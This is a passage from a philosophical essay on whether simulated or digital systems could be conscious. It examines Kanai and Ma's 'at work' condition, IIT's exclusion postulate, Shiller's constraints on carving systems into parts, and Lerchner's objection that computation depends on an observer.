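But rust can also affect a part that is working. Suppose Klara opens the drains by pulling a chain, and larger troughs have heavier plugs. To add 1 to 3, Klara only has to open the ones and twos drains. To add 1 to 7, it would also have to open the fours drain. Over many runs that start from 3, the chain rusts until it could still lift the two lighter plugs but would snap if it had to lift the fours plug.

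Every plug in Klara still rises as it did before, and the chain works on every run. But the rust has removed the alternative that the same chain carried. That alternative counts under Kanai and Ma's condition, so Klara's structure has changed. If the toothache depends on that structure, it could change too.

The structure would change because of what the thinner chain could no longer lift. A defender could point out that the chain also stretches slightly more under the same load, so the activity isn't quite the same, but the structure would change however little the chain stretched. Klein's dispositional account avoids this problem because lifting the heaviest plug is a disposition the chain doesn't exercise on this run. Kanai and Ma say their answer goes beyond the dispositional reply. The rusting chain shows one way it does, and this difference makes it harder for them to say that only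 what happens on the run matters.

The condition also doesn't follow from Kanai and Ma's definition of intrinsic structure as easily as they suggest. They say an idle part fails two requirements: interventions must have systematic effects, and renaming the parts must not change the structure. But if someone lifted one of Olympia's floats by hand, its chain would start the same copy of Klara every time, and renaming the copies wouldn't change that. So the idle copies seem to pass both tests, and Kanai and Ma need a separate reason to require that a part be at work.

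### What counts as one component

The condition also depends on where one component ends and another begins. The rule for y in the register example uses XOR, and a computer can store XOR as a table of four entries. During the run with inputs 1, 0 and 1, it reads three of them:

| Old x | Input u | Stored value of the next y | Read on this run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | yes, at the second step |
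| 0 | 1 | 1 | yes, at the first step |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | yes, at the third step |

Suppose an engineer changes the unread entry from 1 to 0. The run stays the same, and the computer still uses both registers at every step. The alternative in the third row counts if the x register carries it, because the computer uses that register, but not if the memory cell storing the entry carries it, because the computer never reads that cell. Kanai and Ma specify what the registers do but not how the machine stores the rule that updates them, so their example doesn't settle which answer is right.

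The same question arises for the 117-unit computer, which stores the target's table, because a run may never use some of the rows. If each row is a separate component, the unused rows don't count, and the computer lacks alternatives that the original network's working units carry. Kanai and Ma would then have their own reason to agree with Findlay and colleagues that the simulation loses something. If the rows belong to one working memory, the alternatives count, but then deleting a row that the run never uses would also matter. Kanai and Ma say only that a stored-program computer may or may not qualify.

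The example does suggest an answer about silent parts. A register that holds 0 is still at work, because the computer reads the 0 and uses it. By the same standard, the veto gate in the three-gate circuit is at work even when it sends a 0, so removing it would change the structure. A neuron that sends no spike is a harder case. If other neurons respond to the lack of a spike as the computer responds to a 0, the neuron may be at work too. If they respond only to spikes that arrive, it is idle, and the other states it could have been in don't count, although they do on IIT. The answer could also depend on the period considered, since a neuron that is silent for a minute may have fired shortly before.

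### Where a simulated part is

The dispute with IIT is partly about which units to analyse. If we look only at the simulated values in the 117-unit computer, and only once every eight updates, they follow the same 16-row table as the original network. Setting the simulated P to 1 also has the same effect on later values as setting the real P to 1, so at this coarser level the two systems seem to have the same structure.

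IIT allows larger units made of several smaller ones, but each larger unit must have cause-effect power of its own. Marshall and colleagues say that grouping the computer's parts doesn't restore the structure, because the units the computer really has don't match the ones that matter to the simulation. Under IIT's *exclusion* postulate, a system is conscious only at the level of detail where its integrated information is greatest.

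*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* rejects the assumption that the analysis of a computer must start from its hardware elements, since a unit might be a combination of them. Kanai and Ma also allow that a system could have experiences at more than one level, so a simulated mind might be conscious whatever was true of the circuits beneath it. They don't claim to have refuted exclusion, and they accept that whether a simulation can be conscious depends on whether exclusion holds. Unlike IIT, their account has no rule for choosing the right level.

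*Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness* (Shiller 2023) calls a way of dividing a system into parts and states a *carving*. On the most liberal form of functionalism, a system has the organisation of a human brain if all the claims about that organisation are true of the system under some carving. Without some restriction on which carvings count, it is too easy to find one that fits a machine.

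Shiller tests this with a machine he calls the Number Mapper. Every possible brain state, input and output has an arbitrary number, and the machine has three registers to hold these numbers. On each cycle, it looks up the current input and brain state in a huge table, then writes the numbers for the next brain state and the output. No separate part of the machine represents a single neuron. A simulated neuron "fires" whenever the brain-state register holds any of the numbers on a very long list.

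The Number Mapper responds correctly to every input, and its states change as a brain's would. Shiller thinks it plausibly isn't conscious, and he surveys restrictions that would exclude it and similar cases:

| Constraint | What it requires | Case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Contiguity | the material of each part is connected | people who each play a neuron and communicate by radio |
| Independence | where a part is doesn't depend on the states of other parts | a pointer that picks out one frozen brain after another |
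| Separateness | no material belongs to two parts | the Number Mapper, where one number settles the state of every part |
| Naturalness | parts and states aren't arbitrary groupings | the Number Mapper, where unrelated numbers count as the same state |

Shiller doesn't endorse any of these as they stand, and he warns that the human brain might fail to meet some of them. Naturalness also comes in degrees, so if it's vague how much is enough, consciousness may be vague too. He concludes more generally that the parts need some underlying unity. He regards digital computers as mixed cases, and suggests that current designs aren't suitable for building systems that are unambiguously conscious. He attributes this to particular technical choices, so other designs might be suitable.

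The 117-unit computer shows why such a machine is hard to classify. Unlike the Number Mapper, it keeps the simulated values of P and Q in separate places in its registers, but it uses the same machinery to work out their next values. The computer can therefore satisfy separateness if a part is just the place where a value is kept, but P and Q overlap if a part also includes whatever makes it respond.

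None of the four constraints concerns what happens on the actual run. If a computer satisfied all of them and then lost a response it wasn't going to use, we couldn't tell from the constraints whether its experience had changed. Someone who accepts Shiller's constraints therefore still needs something like Klein's exercised dispositions or Kanai and Ma's condition to decide which unused responses matter.

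### Who decides what belongs to the system

In 2026, Lerchner raised the more basic objection that a physical system has no computational structure until someone imposes one. Ma and Kanai report his argument in a companion paper. The same changing voltage could stand for Beethoven's Fifth, the same piece backwards and upside down, or a list of stock prices. On Lerchner's view, a conscious observer has to divide continuous physical change into symbols before any computation exists, so computation presupposes consciousness and can't produce it.

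Ma and Kanai agree that labels depend on an observer, but they separate labelling from two other choices. The first is where to draw the system's boundary, which variables to describe it with and which interventions to consider. The second is the level of detail. Renaming a voltage doesn't change any prediction about what the system will do, but a choice of variables can be wrong, because it may lead researchers to predict effects that don't appear when they intervene.

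They illustrate this with a small attractor network, whose nodes adjust until they settle into one of several stored patterns. If someone disturbs one node slightly, the others may pull it back, but a different disturbance may send the whole network into another pattern. Renaming the nodes affects neither result.

Lerchner's objection extends to this reply, because deciding which interventions to consider could also be a way of choosing symbols. Ma and Kanai answer that this decision leads to predictions that experiments can contradict. Lerchner also argues that adding sensors to a computer doesn't help, since a converter turns continuous voltages into whole numbers according to a scheme that someone chose. Ma and Kanai reply that once the converter is in place, what the circuits do with its signals is a physical fact. Neurons also turn continuous changes into all-or-nothing spikes, so discreteness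 alone can't disqualify a computer, though Ma and Kanai note that Lerchner's main complaint is about meaning.

This answer works well for labels and for many choices of variables. It works less well for the boundary of the system. Several of the earlier cases depend on that boundary, including the dispute over whether an idle voltage clamp is part of the computation.

Whether people count the clamp as part of the system or as part of its surroundings, they can correctly predict what every intervention would do, as long as those who place it outside still keep track of it. No experiment on the neurons would show that either group had drawn the boundary in the wrong place. Ma and Kanai admit that they have no principle for deriving the boundary from the system itself, and they leave that choice to theories of consciousness and the evidence for them.
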